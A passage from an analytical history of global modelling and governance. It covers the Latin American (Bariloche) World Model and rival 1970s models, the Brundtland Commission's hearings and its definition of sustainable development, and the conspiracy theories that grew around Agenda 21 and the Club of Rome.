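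## The objection from poorer countries: the Latin American World Model

Latin American scientists objected to World3 before the Sussex group did, and on different grounds. About twenty of them heard Dennis Meadows present the model at the Club of Rome's 1971 seminar in Rio de Janeiro. According to *The limits to growth and development* (Melsted, Mody and colleagues, 2026), the scientists replied that two-thirds of humanity already lived in crises like those the MIT team was predicting. They also feared that a policy of "global equilibrium" would preserve the existing inequality between countries.

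### What a world average hides

In *World Models*, Hughes (1985) started a simulation with yearly output per person in 1980 set at about $11,600 in the United States, $430 in Africa and $270 in his Asian region. If growth had stopped everywhere that year, output per person in the United States would have stayed at 43 times the Asian figure. A model with a single average income for the whole world would show that income had become stable, but not this gap.

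People in poor countries can become richer without world growth only if people in rich countries give something up. Average income does rise in the MIT team's stable run, and the Club of Rome's executive committee wanted rich countries to share their wealth. But World3 did not divide the world into regions, so it could not show whether sharing would work. A month before publication, Carroll Wilson warned Peccei that the book's implications for poorer countries were "very disturbing" and that the Club's rhetoric would not change anyone's mind there. Senegal's president, Léopold Senghor, later said that Western people stuffed themselves with fat and sugar, while his own people still needed "a minimum of growth".

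The critics also disagreed with the MIT team about which disaster was urgent. Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) wrote in *Catastrophe or New Society* that the predicted catastrophe was "already a reality for the majority of mankind", who lived with hunger, illiteracy, bad housing and early death. Defenders of the MIT team could answer that poor people would suffer most in a later collapse and so had the most to gain from preventing one. That is a good reason for rich countries to consume less, but it only weakly supports ending growth in poor ones.

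### How the model worked

After the Rio meeting, nineteen researchers, mostly from Argentina, Brazil and Chile, set out to build a different model. They worked at the Fundación Bariloche, an Argentine research foundation, under the geologist Amílcar Herrera. They surveyed minerals, energy and pollution separately and concluded that none of them would impose an absolute physical limit for the foreseeable future. They then used the mathematical model to find out whether each region could meet its people's basic needs, mainly from its own resources, and how soon.

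The model has four regions: the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each region's economy has five sectors, which are food, housing, education, capital goods, and a last sector for all other goods and services. Output depends on both capital and labour, through what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

output = *A* × capital^*a* × labour^(1 − *a*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. In World3, as Hughes points out, output depends on capital alone. If the population and the workforce double while capital stays the same, output in World3 does not change, so income per person falls by half. In the Bariloche model, additional people are partly an asset because they add to output. If *a* is 0.5, the same doubling raises output by 41%, and income per person falls by 29%.

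At each point in a run, the program divides capital and labour among the sectors to maximise life expectancy at birth. Suppose that one more unit of resources would add 0.6 years to life expectancy if it went to food, 0.4 years if it went to housing and 0.1 years if it went to other consumer goods. The program puts resources into food until everyone has enough calories and more food would add nothing, and then into housing. The team preferred life expectancy to national income because it better reflects how people live. Better living conditions also reduce births in the model, and the team thought improving them was the only adequate way to slow population growth.

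But life expectancy is also an average, here taken over areas as large as a continent. The team acknowledged great disparities within its regions but said that data from poorer countries were too scarce and unreliable to divide the regions further. It dealt with this inequality mainly by assuming that governments would remove it.

### When each region would meet its needs

The team assumed that countries would begin to adopt the necessary policies by 1980. The table combines the investment shares Hughes reports for the main run with the dates Melsted and colleagues give.

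| Region | Share of output invested | Basic needs met |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Rises from 18.2% to 25% | Early 1990s |
| Africa | Rises from 15.1% to 25% | By 2010 |
| Asia | Rises from 16% to 25% | Not met at first; by 2020 with food imports |

Asia failed at first because its population grew and food became more expensive to produce. This counts in the model's favour because it shows that the team had not simply written the desired result into the program, which reviewers later accused the Earth4All modellers of doing. The team then let Asia import food from the other regions, which solved the problem in the model but weakened the principle of self-reliance, because Asia now depended on other regions having spare food and being willing to export it.

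### A goal stated in advance

Herrera and colleagues called their model "quite explicitly normative", meaning that they chose a goal and asked how it could be reached. Like the Sussex critics, they argued that every long-term forecast rests on values. They concluded that the usual distinction between projecting trends and pursuing goals was unjustified.

Their openness is a strength, because a reader who thinks that life expectancy is the wrong goal, or that four basic needs are too few, knows what to dispute. But they went too far in rejecting the distinction. Values affect which claims researchers choose to study, but different evidence would refute each one. The MIT team's claim would be wrong if present trends continued without a collapse, while the Bariloche team's would be wrong if countries adopted its policies and people still went hungry.

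A successful run shows at most that a goal is possible under the model's assumptions. This helps rebut the claim that physical limits make it impossible to end poverty, but it does not show that the outcome is likely. The Bariloche team did not explain how countries would come to adopt its policies, arguing that nobody can predict how social change happens. The MIT team had been just as unrealistic when it set births equal to deaths from 1975. But a political upheaval on the scale the Bariloche team wanted could destroy capital and kill people, and the dates it gave do not account for this.

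The team also proposed replacing private ownership of land and industry with collective management. The runs give little support to this proposal, because the model does not distinguish between capitalist and socialist countries. A reader could accept the results and still prefer any other system that distributes food, housing and schooling just as equally.

The assumptions about food were much more hopeful than the MIT team's, as Hughes found when he compared the two.

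| | MIT team | Bariloche team |
|---|---|---|
| Land available for farming | Under 2 billion hectares by the mid-21st century | Up to 3.2 billion hectares |
| Highest cost of preparing new land | $100,000 per hectare | $6,000 per hectare |
| Needed to double crop yields | Six times the inputs, including fertiliser | About 1.5 times the fertiliser |

The Bariloche team also assumed that losses after harvest would fall from 30% to 10% over twenty years, at no cost. It was more cautious about technical progress, using slower rates than it had found in historical data. But the model contains no limited stock of any mineral or fuel, so it could not show one running out. The team also assumed that a society without excessive consumption would be compatible with its environment. The model is therefore a weak test of whether physical limits exist.

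The project's mandate was little better than the Club of Rome's. In *Latin American World Model*, a collection of 1974 papers published by Bruckmann (1976), Herrera states that everyone should take a full part in all social decisions. Yet a few specialists had written the plan and settled their disagreements by majority opinion. They partly answered this objection by fixing only four needs, which they thought all people shared, and leaving later generations to decide what to do once these were met. They also had closer experience of a poor region than the MIT team. But nobody in Africa or Asia had asked them to set goals for those continents. For wider representation, the project would have needed members from there, as the Brundtland Commission later had.

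### Why the models of the 1970s disagreed

Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel answered the complaint about averages differently, by dividing the world into regions in *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974), the second report to the Club of Rome. Jhirad, Lowe and Strigini count ten regions in *The Limits to Capitalist Growth* (1975). Mesarovic and Pestel expected separate regional catastrophes instead of one global collapse, and in almost all their scenarios large numbers of people could starve in South Asia. They recommended "organic growth", in which poor regions grow while rich ones slow down. Their model limits how much a poor region can borrow, so poor regions generally grow slowly unless rich countries give more aid.

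The economist Wassily Leontief led a study for the United Nations, published in 1977, that was much more hopeful. He used input-output analysis, which starts from the goods people want and calculates what industries must produce to supply them:

total output = (*I* − *A*)^(−1) × final demand

*A* is a table of what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of output, and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. If a single industry uses up 20 cents of its own product for every dollar's worth it makes, it must produce 100/(1 − 0.2), or $125, of goods to supply customers with $100. The calculation gives the production required but doesn't test whether the industry can achieve it. In Leontief's results, the world used 5.2 times as much petroleum in 2000 as in 1970, which Hughes thought hardly any geologist would believe possible.

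Leontief's group found that average income in rich countries could fall from 12 times that in poor countries in 1980 to 7.7 times in 2000 without radical social change. This would require the Middle East and Africa to raise investment from 20% to 41% of output. Middle-income Latin American countries would run yearly deficits equal to 27% of their output by 2000. Most runs of the model did not restrict such deficits, and so in effect assumed that lenders would keep financing them.

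The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen coordinated another report to the Club, *Reshaping the International Order* (1976), known as RIO. He and his colleagues, who came from both rich and poor countries, proposed that governments negotiate new international rules on matters such as trade, money and food. They built no world model, so nobody can re-run their report with different numbers, but diplomats could discuss its proposals one by one.

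Hughes, a political scientist, traced the disagreements between the computer models to their builders' views of the world. In his account, these views influenced which relationships the builders included, and then which numbers they chose where experts disagreed. He tested the idea with a model of his own, International Futures. He kept the same starting point in 1980 and changed the settings to imitate the assumptions of other groups. These are some of his results for 2025:

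| Assumptions | World output (trillions of 1980 dollars) | Average income in rich regions as a multiple of that in poor regions | Deaths from starvation since 1980 | Carbon dioxide above pre-industrial level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes's own | 33.8 | 12.5 | 16 million | 42% |
| Like the MIT team's | 10.4 | 10.6 | 2.27 billion | 34% |
| Like Leontief's | 44.2 | 5.6 | None | 58% |
| Like the Bariloche team's | 57.2 | 6.1 | None | 56% |

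A single program could produce either a collapse or fivefold growth from the 1980 world output of $11.4 trillion. This is good evidence that the assumptions matter more than the computing. It does not prove that Hughes found the exact causes, because, as he noted, very different models can give identical results. He also suspected that his program exaggerated the benefits of cutting military spending, which would favour the run based on Bariloche.

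In Hughes's model, carbon dioxide rises most in the runs that are best for the poor. The rise affects nothing else in the model, so these runs cannot show whether the world could reach the incomes they project without serious damage to the climate.

The Bariloche team, Mesarovic and Pestel, and a Dutch group that modelled world agriculture did agree that South Asia would have particular difficulty feeding its people. Agreement among groups with such different politics is better evidence than the agreement between World2 and World3, though the three groups may have relied on some of the same statistics.

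### The Club of Rome and the Club de Dakar

The Club of Rome helped the Bariloche group from the start, although some people called the group the "anti-Club of Rome". The Club paid for a feasibility study, and Peccei commented on drafts. Canada's International Development Research Centre then financed the model, at an estimated cost of $81,000. Melsted and colleagues connect Peccei's interest to his earlier work for ADELA, an investment company that put money from large foreign firms into Latin American businesses. His 1965 speech in Buenos Aires marked ADELA's opening. Melsted and colleagues think this background influenced the Club as much as the OECD did.

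The Club invited the team to present the model in Berlin in October 1974, but the team had the impression that the Club did not fully endorse their approach. The Club published no commentary on the report and left its publication to the Canadian funder. Still, paying for a rival study was good procedure, and more than most groups do for their critics.

The report appeared in the year of Argentina's military coup. The foundation shrank from 220 full-time employees to fifteen, and many of the model's builders spent years in exile. The idea of basic needs lasted longer, because several United Nations bodies, including the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, adopted it.

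African and European politicians, businessmen and experts founded the Club de Dakar in Senegal in December 1974. Its leader, Mohamed Diawara, the planning minister of Ivory Coast, wanted European companies to build factories in Africa, where a young population could supply the labour. He expected African economies to gain technology and exports in return. The Bariloche team, by contrast, blamed much of the world's poverty on poor countries' dependence on rich ones. Diawara and the Bariloche team both rejected the idea that physical limits should stop poor countries from developing, but they disagreed about almost everything else, so neither could claim to speak for poor countries as a whole.

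The Club de Dakar copied the Club of Rome's name and its form, a private circle of prominent people. It depended heavily on its founder, Diawara. In 1984 the authorities arrested him for embezzling regional development funds. A court in Burkina Faso sentenced him to fifteen years in prison, and the Club soon dissolved.

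## The case for public hearings: the Brundtland Commission

The Bariloche team wanted everyone to take part in social decisions, but it set goals for Africa and Asia without asking anyone there. Advocates of public hearings say experts should listen to the people their plans would affect while there is still time to change the plans.

Supporters of public hearings argue that they bring out knowledge experts may lack. The farmers along an irrigation canal know which fields have turned salty, who controls the gates and why the last scheme failed. An engineer who knows how much water the canal can carry may find none of this in the statistics. Supporters also argue that, in fairness, people who will be harmed by a decision have a claim to be heard even if they know nothing the experts do not.

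It is easier to justify hearings by the knowledge they gather than by people's claim to be heard. A single farmer's report of a dry well is useful even if nobody else comes, whereas the claim to be heard requires that everyone affected has a reasonable chance to speak. Neither justification gives the organisers a mandate, because people who testify have not agreed to let the listeners decide for them.

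The World Commission on Environment and Development, usually called the Brundtland Commission after its chair, is a good test of both arguments. It held hearings on five continents, and many of its papers survive.

### A mandate from the United Nations

In December 1983 the United Nations General Assembly passed resolution 38/161, which called for a special commission to propose long-term environmental strategies for the year 2000 and beyond. According to an annexe to *Our Common Future* (1987), the report of the resulting World Commission on Environment and Development, the UN Secretary-General appointed a chair and a vice-chair, who together chose the other members. At least half of these had to come from developing countries.

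Hans Christian Bugge reports in *Historien om Brundtlandrapporten* (2014) that Jimmy Carter, the former American president, was the first choice for chair, but that Ronald Reagan's government objected. Gro Harlem Brundtland took the post instead. Bugge advised her and attended the Commission's last four meetings. Brundtland led Norway's Labour Party and had been both environment minister and prime minister. Her vice-chair was Mansour Khalid, a former foreign minister of Sudan.

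Twelve of the 22 members who finished the work came from Africa, Latin America and the poorer countries of Asia and the Middle East. Most members were current or former ministers, diplomats or senior officials, and three were women. One member, Saburo Okita, was from the Club of Rome's executive committee.

The Commission's mandate was much firmer than the Club of Rome's, but it was indirect. Governments, not all of them elected, had authorised the Secretary-General to choose two people, who then chose the rest. The members served as individuals and took no instructions from their governments, so they could contradict those governments, but no electorate could remove them. They also had considerable freedom to define their task. Brundtland, Khalid and the Commission's secretary-general, Jim MacNeill, added "development" to the Commission's name, and the members wrote their own statement of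 its mandate.

Eight governments that had helped to create the Commission provided its first funds, and other governments and foundations contributed later. The United States gave nothing. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN holds environmental `jam session'* (1986) reported that the State Department considered the Commission just another UN study, and that Congress did not provide the requested $1.5 million. The Commission closed at the end of 1987, as planned, so its members had no permanent organisation to protect.

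### What happened at a hearing

At their first official meeting, in October 1984, the Commission's members decided that their work would be "open, visible, and participatory". Over the next two and a half years they travelled to Indonesia, Norway, Brazil, Canada, Zimbabwe, Kenya, the Soviet Union and Japan. Hundreds of organisations and individuals testified, and the Commission received more than 800 written submissions, totalling over 10,000 pages. One submission in Brazil was *Preservation of the Indian people and of tropical rain forests* (1985).

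*Overall Schedule for the Third Official Meeting of the Commission* (Lindner, 1985) allotted about thirteen hours over two days to public hearings in Oslo in June 1985. Warren Lindner, the Commission's secretary, expected 150 to 180 people, including some 35 members, advisers and staff. If everyone else had spoken, each would have had about six minutes, with no time for questions.

Those who submitted statements included the Nordic governments, the World Resources Institute in Washington and Natur og Ungdom, a Norwegian youth organisation. The Commission's members then met in private for three days. Eight invited guests, most of them specialists, joined them to help discuss subjects such as population, food and acid rain. Experts could therefore take part in these discussions, while ordinary witnesses mainly gave evidence beforehand.

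Per Lindblom, of the International Federation of Institutes of Advanced Studies, testified in Oslo that the problems of the day "do not come with a tag marked energy or economy" and were basically political, economic and cultural. The Club of Rome's founders had said much the same about the "problematique". The Commission printed his words in a box in its report, as it did those of many other witnesses, but a note at the front says that these quotations "do not necessarily reflect the views of the Commission". The warning was fair, because witnesses disagreed with one another, but it means that being quoted does not prove a witness influenced the Commission.

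The report's footnotes are better evidence of the hearings' influence. At the Ottawa hearing in 1986, M. Sweatman of the International Wilderness Leadership Foundation proposed a World Conservation Bank. In its final chapter, the Commission suggested a special banking facility that could lend money to protect important habitats, and credited Sweatman in a footnote. In another footnote, it traced the idea of a "foreign policy for environment" to a joint submission by Nordic organisations in Oslo.

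Outsiders could therefore get a proposal into the report. But both of these proposals came from organisations used to writing about policy, so they are weak evidence that the hearings brought in local knowledge that farmers have and experts lack.

### Who was able to speak

The Commission's staff saw early on that access was unequal. In March 1985 they drafted a paper for the members, *Information Strategy of the Commission* (World Commission on Environment and Development, 1985). MacNeill had written to about 200 non-governmental organisations. Institutes in North America and western Europe had responded well, but he worried about the other regions, so he wrote again to 116 organisations that had attended a conference in Nairobi.

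The paper also explains that invitations were not enough because few organisations had the money, staff or political freedom to take part. Organisations wanted to be represented in the Commission's work but could not agree on who should represent them. Anyone who tried to consult the world would face these difficulties, because people with the least money and freedom are also the hardest to reach.

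According to the same paper, governments were the Commission's "priority audience", and public hearings were among the events that could attract journalists. This somewhat supports the suspicion that the hearings were partly for show. But the Commission could seek publicity and still listen, and the staff wrote the paper before most of the hearings took place.

The Ottawa hearing a year later still drew a fairly narrow range of witnesses. The Christian Science Monitor described dozens of them, mostly Canadians, in a conference room at the foreign ministry, and said that the Commission's testimony came largely from environmental groups and government agencies. Thomas Stoel, speaking for a coalition of American environmental organisations, asked for limits on population growth, less consumption of scarce resources and debt forgiveness for the poorest countries.

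Bugge remembers the hearings as much broader than this. He describes meetings with people who lived with poverty and environmental damage every day, and adds that some host governments disliked the meetings. Both accounts may be right, since the Commission visited very different countries.

The Commission claimed to be safeguarding the interests of future generations, but people not yet born could not take part in its hearings. The members asked especially for the views of young people, who would live with the results for longer than the members would.

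### How the text changed

MacNeill's secretariat in Geneva prepared most of the texts that the members discussed, and experts and research institutes supplied more than 75 further studies. The members criticised the drafts, and the staff rewrote them. Like the Club of Rome's Alexander King, MacNeill came from the OECD, where he had directed work on the environment.

The historian Iris Borowy followed this process through minutes, recordings and drafts. In *The Brundtland Commission* (2013), she writes that the members easily agreed at first that environmental protection and economic development support each other, but that the Oslo hearing made some of them doubt it. As one Scandinavian group after another described the damage from industry, members from poorer countries saw that even rich Norway had trouble dealing with it. Emil Salim, an Indonesian minister, asked Mats Segnestam, a Swedish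 conservationist, how growth and environmental protection could be reconciled if growth caused the damage. Segnestam replied that he had expected the Commission to answer that question.

This is the clearest case of a hearing that affected the members' thinking. It is an odd example for advocates of participation, because members from poorer countries learned from witnesses from some of the richest countries in the world.

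The next argument began among the members themselves. Shridath Ramphal of Guyana, who headed the Commonwealth's secretariat, attacked a staff paper for ignoring politics. Poor countries accepted hazardous waste and farmed in ways that eroded their soil, he argued, because poverty and global inequality left them little choice. Over the next two years the emphasis of the drafts moved back and forth, as Borowy's account shows:

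| Date | Main emphasis of the text |
|---|---|
| June 1985 | The world economy spreads environmental damage |
| October 1985 | Poverty causes damage, and a wealthy few largely control world development |
| May 1986 | Rising wealth, population and demand run into natural limits |
| June 1986 | Development must meet people's needs now and in the future |
| September 1986 | Poor countries need growth, which depends on growth in rich countries |
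| April 1987 | Growth must continue but change in content, with most attention to poverty |

Bugge thinks the hearings did much to help the members agree on what the problems were, and probably helped turn the discussion towards poverty. But he calls the role of the members from developing countries decisive, which suggests that choosing members from many countries changed the text more than hearing witnesses did. The two effects are hard to separate, since Ramphal and Salim might have been less persuasive if their colleagues had not seen poor districts for themselves.

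The claim that the secretariat wrote the report and the hearings were only for show is therefore too simple. The staff drafted the text, but the members made them rewrite the central chapters several times. According to Bugge, the final stage was largely a negotiation between members who had agreed that the report must be unanimous. When they finished the chapter on the international economy, the American member, William Ruckelshaus, said with a smile, "I'll get hell when I come back to Washington with this!" Witnesses at the hearings took no part in this negotiation and had no vote on the result.

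### Population and nuclear power

Brundtland wrote in her foreword that the members' differences over population had at first seemed "unbridgeable". Members from developing countries, in particular, did not want to call population growth a problem. The final chapter reflects both sides, with one section on managing population growth and another, "From Liability to Asset", on improving people's health and education. Like the Bariloche team, the Commission treated people as a resource as well as a burden.

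Nuclear power became more contentious after the accident at Chernobyl in April 1986. The catalogue of the *Verbatim transcripts of the Public Hearings* lists it among the subjects of the Moscow hearings that December. The Commission called its section "Nuclear Energy: Unsolved Problems" and concluded that nuclear power was justifiable only if there were solid solutions to those problems. Opponents could take this conclusion as a reason to close reactors, and supporters as a reason to improve them.

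The dispute returned when governments began to use sustainable development as a standard. The IAEA, the international agency for nuclear energy, later warned that a UN body might declare nuclear power inconsistent with sustainable development, and that this could restrict the industry in unexpected ways.

### The definition and the conflict over growth

The Commission defined sustainable development as development that meets today's needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The wording came mainly from Nitin Desai, an Indian economist on the staff, who sent the members a paper in June 1986. The idea was older, and the Environment & Society Portal's *Our Common Future* mentions the influence of the *World Conservation Strategy*, which an international conservation union published in 1980.

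Desai's paper was more demanding than the famous sentence. He wanted the rich to keep their consumption within a range that everyone could eventually reach and nature could support. He considered growth essential where people lacked basic necessities, and acceptable elsewhere if it was sustainable and did not exploit others. He also wrote that physical limits existed but were hard to locate.

The published report is softer on limits. It says that sustainable development implies them, but describes them as dependent on technology and social organisation, not absolute. Borowy therefore goes too far in writing that the Commission replaced the word "limits" altogether with "thresholds". The Commission also recommended growth of at least 3% a year in low-income countries.

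Bugge confirms that the softening was deliberate. The members knew that governments would immediately reject anything that looked like a second *Limits to Growth*. Ruckelshaus had told The Christian Science Monitor that the report should contain as little accusation as possible.

The Commission's compromise was that growth must become less damaging, but it could not show that improvement on the scale required was possible everywhere. The MIT team and the Sussex group had already disagreed about whether it was. Total environmental damage equals output multiplied by the damage per unit of output. If output grows by 3% a year for fifty years, it becomes about 4.4 times as large. Damage per unit then has to fall by 77% to keep total damage constant, and by 89% to halve it.

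Wolfgang Sachs, a German critic of development policy, argued in the early 1990s that the phrase "sustainable development" had changed what people were trying to preserve. Governments could now talk of sustaining development, whereas conservationists had wanted to sustain nature. In his view, the Commission made growth respectable again by treating it as part of the cure for environmental damage, without reconciling it with the environment.

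There is some evidence for this objection. In its resolution welcoming the report, the United Nations General Assembly stressed "a new approach to economic growth, as an essential prerequisite for eradication of poverty". Borowy also describes an early 1990s study, led by Olav Bjerkholt of Statistics Norway, that used a model to test the Commission's recommendations. The researchers found that the plan relied on unrealistically large payments from rich countries to poor ones. Even with those payments, the plan would probably not have both raised living standards and reduced environmental damage. This result depends on the model's assumptions.

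David Victor, an American political scientist, argues in *Sustainable development* that "woolly thinking and interest-group politics" later undermined the concept, which lost its original purpose of helping the poor live healthier lives on their own terms. But the commission's definition made this easy, because it did not say whose needs should give way when needs conflict.

Borowy replies that critics overlook the report's radical parts. The Commission wrote that the distribution of power and influence was "at the heart of most environmental and development challenges", and proposed that states accept legal duties to protect the environment. She also doubts that blunter language would have achieved more. In 2000 an international meeting of health activists demanded that rich countries cut consumption and pollution by 90%, and the effect "bordered on zero". This comparison is weak, because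 the activists had no UN mandate and no prime minister to promote their text. Blunt language had also not stopped *Limits to Growth* from attracting attention.

A better reply is that a commission that depends on governments has to write something they can accept, and that even a vague agreement can lead to negotiations. This justifies the report as diplomacy but leaves open Sachs's question of whether the policy would work.

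### From Rio to the Pact for the Future

The Commission had asked the General Assembly to turn its report into a programme of action and to hold an international conference. Governments largely did so. In June 1992, delegates from 172 nations adopted Agenda 21 at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, according to *Our Common Future Is Published* (Banks 2023). Governments also signed conventions there on climate change and biological diversity, and Bugge points out that the Commission had proposed both.

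Agenda 21 gave participation a formal place in UN environmental policy. It named nine "major groups" that should help carry out the programme, among them women, young people, indigenous people, farmers, trade unions and business. Since the programme was not legally binding, governments could easily endorse it. Bugge thinks governments have been willing to adopt ambitious programmes mainly when they are not binding, and that "sustainable development" has often meant business as usual in practice. Opponents later treated Agenda 21 as a threat to national sovereignty.

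The UN consulted far more people about the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015. In its My World survey, nearly ten million people, or about one in 750 worldwide, each chose six priorities from a list of sixteen. Some countries supplied many more votes than others. Education ranked first and action on climate change last, but governments adopted a goal on each, so the ranking clearly did not decide the list. This may have been wise, but it shows that people can take part in a survey without having a say in the decision.

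For its 75th anniversary in 2020, the UN asked people about their hopes and fears for the future, and more than 1.5 million took part. The Secretary-General drew on their answers in proposing a Summit of the Future, where governments adopted the Pact for the Future and a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Outside organisations could comment while member states' diplomats negotiated the text. The participation figures measure how many people the UN reached, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone changed the wording. The Pact has no footnotes like those in *Our Common Future*, which at least let a reader trace Sweatman's proposal for a bank from a hearing in Ottawa to the final chapter.

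## The objection from sovereignty, and the conspiracy theories: Agenda 21 to the Great Reset

Defenders of national sovereignty think the main fault of global projects is that people can speak at a hearing or answer a United Nations survey but cannot vote the plan down. They argue that only governments answerable to their own citizens should set goals for how those citizens live, because citizens can vote those governments out.

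Their argument is strongest when a distant body's goals reach local government. Agenda 21, the plan for sustainable development that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, could do this in several steps:

1. Diplomats and UN officials negotiate a text.
2. The American president endorses it without asking the Senate, which has to approve treaties but not non-binding plans.
3. The text calls on local authorities to act. Agenda 21 asked most of them to agree on a "local Agenda 21" with their residents by 1996.
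4. A town joins an association such as ICLEI, the International Council for Local Environmental Initiatives, and its planners adopt methods that the association recommends.
5. A landowner finds that the new plan stops her building on her land, and she has no vote on most of the people who set the original goal.

Defenders of Agenda 21 answer that it has no legal force. This is true, but it is also why no legislature had to vote on it. A better answer is that the landowner can vote against the local politicians who applied the goal. In Carroll County, Maryland, all five commissioners lost their seats over their support for ICLEI, according to *Agenda 21* (Beirich, Potok and colleagues, 2014), a report for the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that campaigns against extremism. The people who set the goals therefore had influence without being accountable for it, but they could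 not force a county to do anything.

The World Economic Forum has even less of a mandate than the UN. Klaus Schwab founded it in 1971 as a meeting for European managers, and it now brings together executives and politicians every year at Davos in Switzerland. About 1,000 leading companies, chosen by a Forum committee, fund it. People can criticise the Forum without believing in a secret plan. The BBC's *What is the Great Reset* treats it as a fair question whether unelected people like Schwab should be able to lobby so prominently for changes to the world economy. Critics on the left have long complained that the Forum helps to justify global capitalism.

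### Where the objection becomes a conspiracy theory

Butter, Hatzikidi and Jeitler, in *Populism and Conspiracy Theory*, define a conspiracy theory as the usually baseless assumption that a group of evildoers is secretly manipulating events for sinister ends. Such theories also assume that nothing happens by accident, that nothing is as it seems, and that everything is connected.

Objecting that Agenda 21 gives UN officials too much influence over land use is an argument about mandate, while saying that its real purpose is to abolish private property, and that the published text hides this, is a factual claim that requires evidence. Many opponents of Agenda 21 had no evidence of a hidden purpose. According to a post by environmental lawyers at ACOEL (2013), the text explicitly contradicts their claims, but the lack of evidence only deepened their belief in a conspiracy. Their claims can't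 be disproved if they treat both evidence and its absence as proof.

Suspicion can be reasonable, since governments and companies do keep secrets and sometimes lie. Bodies like the Club of Rome and the World Economic Forum attract it because they do bring powerful people together in private to discuss how the world should change. The conspiracy theories add the claims that these people control events and intend harm.

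### The Club of Rome as an enemy

The Club of Rome attracted conspiracy theories well before Agenda 21. The American political activist Lyndon LaRouche and his followers accused it of planning genocide in poorer countries by denying them industry and modern technology. His wife, Helga Zepp-LaRouche, founded a rival Club of Life in 1982, and he published *There Are No Limits to Growth* in 1983.

The Bariloche team had criticised the likely effect of ending growth in poor countries, while LaRouche alleged that the Club intended to kill people. His story is hard to reconcile with the Club's support for that team. The Club's closed meetings with heads of government made suspicion easier, but Whitehead's notes describe leaders who feared losing office and did not control events.

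Opponents of climate policy often quote a passage from the Club's 1991 report, *The First Global Revolution*. In it, King and Schneider discussed how governments have used a common enemy to unite their people, and what might unite the world after the Cold War. They wrote that pollution, global warming, water shortages and famine "would fit the bill". People who quote only this sentence present it as a confession that the Club invented global warming as a pretext for world government.

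King and Schneider then rejected the idea. They warned that calling these dangers the enemy would mistake symptoms for causes, since people had caused the dangers, and concluded: "The real enemy, then, is humanity itself." They plainly believed the dangers were real. But their phrase "came up with the idea" sounds like choosing a pretext, and their conclusion was an alarming one for a private group to publish.

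The Club later appeared regularly in other conspiracy theories. Nita Still, a Californian activist whom Beirich and colleagues quote, listed it among the forces behind Agenda 21, along with the Illuminati and the Trilateral Commission. She claimed that they planned to kill 90% of the world's population.

### How Agenda 21 became a plot

Agenda 21 runs to nearly 300 pages but provides for no penalties and brought little money. Countries were to carry it out according to their own "situations, capacities and priorities", as quoted on the personal web page *United Nations Agenda 21 (and Agenda 2030 and New Urban Agenda)*. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, endorsed it for the United States.

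Its supporters described it in much grander terms. In a semi-official 1993 guide, Daniel Sitarz wrote that its programmes would "eventually impact on every human activity on our planet" and that it proposed deep and dramatic changes in society. He meant this as praise, but readers who already feared world government could take it as a threat.

Tom DeWeese, who runs a small organisation called the American Policy Center, attacked the plan almost as soon as governments had adopted it. He called it a "blueprint to turn your community into a little soviet". He and his followers expected the UN to force Americans out of suburban houses and cars and into crowded apartments and public transport. One of the books he distributed has a section presenting the "Delphi Technique", RAND's method of surveying experts by questionnaire, as a form of mind control.

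For years DeWeese worked almost alone. The John Birch Society, an anti-communist group that had once accused President Eisenhower of being a communist agent, sent a correspondent to the Earth Summit but didn't focus on Agenda 21 until much later. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *John Birch Society* (2011), the society sponsored lectures on the subject in eighteen towns and cities in seven states that autumn. The broadcaster Glenn Beck reached far more people through Fox News, and in 2012 he published the novel *Agenda 21*, in which the authorities take children from their parents and assign partners.

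The long delay suggests that the text alone did not cause the backlash. Activists already worried about federal power and property rights took up Agenda 21 nearly twenty years after Rio, when the conservative Tea Party movement was strong. Not all opponents came from the right. Rosa Koire, who founded Democrats Against UN Agenda 21, became involved through zoning disputes in Santa Rosa, California, where she owned property. Zoning does restrict what owners can do with their land, so she started from a real conflict of interests. She then claimed that the UN plan was meant to control all land, water, information and human beings.

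### Local planning and state laws

Opponents mostly fought Agenda 21 at local meetings. Wisconsin Watch's *Little-known UN Agenda 21 cast as threat to freedom* describes a May 2011 meeting in Janesville, Wisconsin, about whether the city should join a state environmental programme called Green Tier. Some attendees handed out literature about Agenda 21, which Al Hulick, a city employee, had never heard of. One resident later told the council that it was an attempt "to take us over from within without firing a shot".

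Hulick's ignorance proves little about where the programme's ideas came from, since an idea can pass from a UN conference to a state agency without every official knowing its history. But a council can judge a programme by its cost and its effect on residents, whatever its origin. The claim of a plot made these things harder to discuss.

By October 2012, 29 members had left ICLEI because of the campaign. In Missoula, Montana, police had to calm a meeting about $1,200 in ICLEI dues. In Baldwin County, Alabama, all nine members of the planning commission resigned after the county commissioners abandoned its plan. CityLab (2014) reported that planning departments often avoided a project if they expected protests against Agenda 21. Karen Trapenberg Frick, a planning scholar at Berkeley who studied the movement, thought this "chilling effect" might matter more than any law.

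In a June 2012 poll by the American Planning Association, 85% of respondents did not know enough about Agenda 21 to judge it, 9% supported it and 6% opposed it. The association represents planners and was not neutral, but the results suggest that a small, determined minority had most of the influence.

By then the campaign had reached national politics. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *RNC Endorses Major Conspiracy Theory of Radical Right* covers a resolution passed in January 2012, in which the Republican National Committee called Agenda 21 a "destructive and insidious scheme" to impose a "socialist/communist redistribution of wealth". The party's platform that August was milder: "We strongly reject the U.N. Agenda 21 as erosive of American sovereignty." A person could agree with that objection without believing anything false about Agenda 21's text. The January resolution also attributes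 a hidden purpose to the plan.

State legislators drew on existing model text. The John Birch Society's *A Model Stop Agenda 21 Bill for State Legislatures* describes Agenda 21 as a plan of "extreme environmentalism, social engineering, and global political control". The small Constitution Party used almost the same words in 2012, with "utopian" in place of "extreme". A critic quoted by the Southern Poverty Law Center (2012) found parts of the Society's text, word for word, in a Tennessee resolution. Copying model bills is common and legitimate in American politics, but it means similar resolutions in many states are not independent evidence of a threat.

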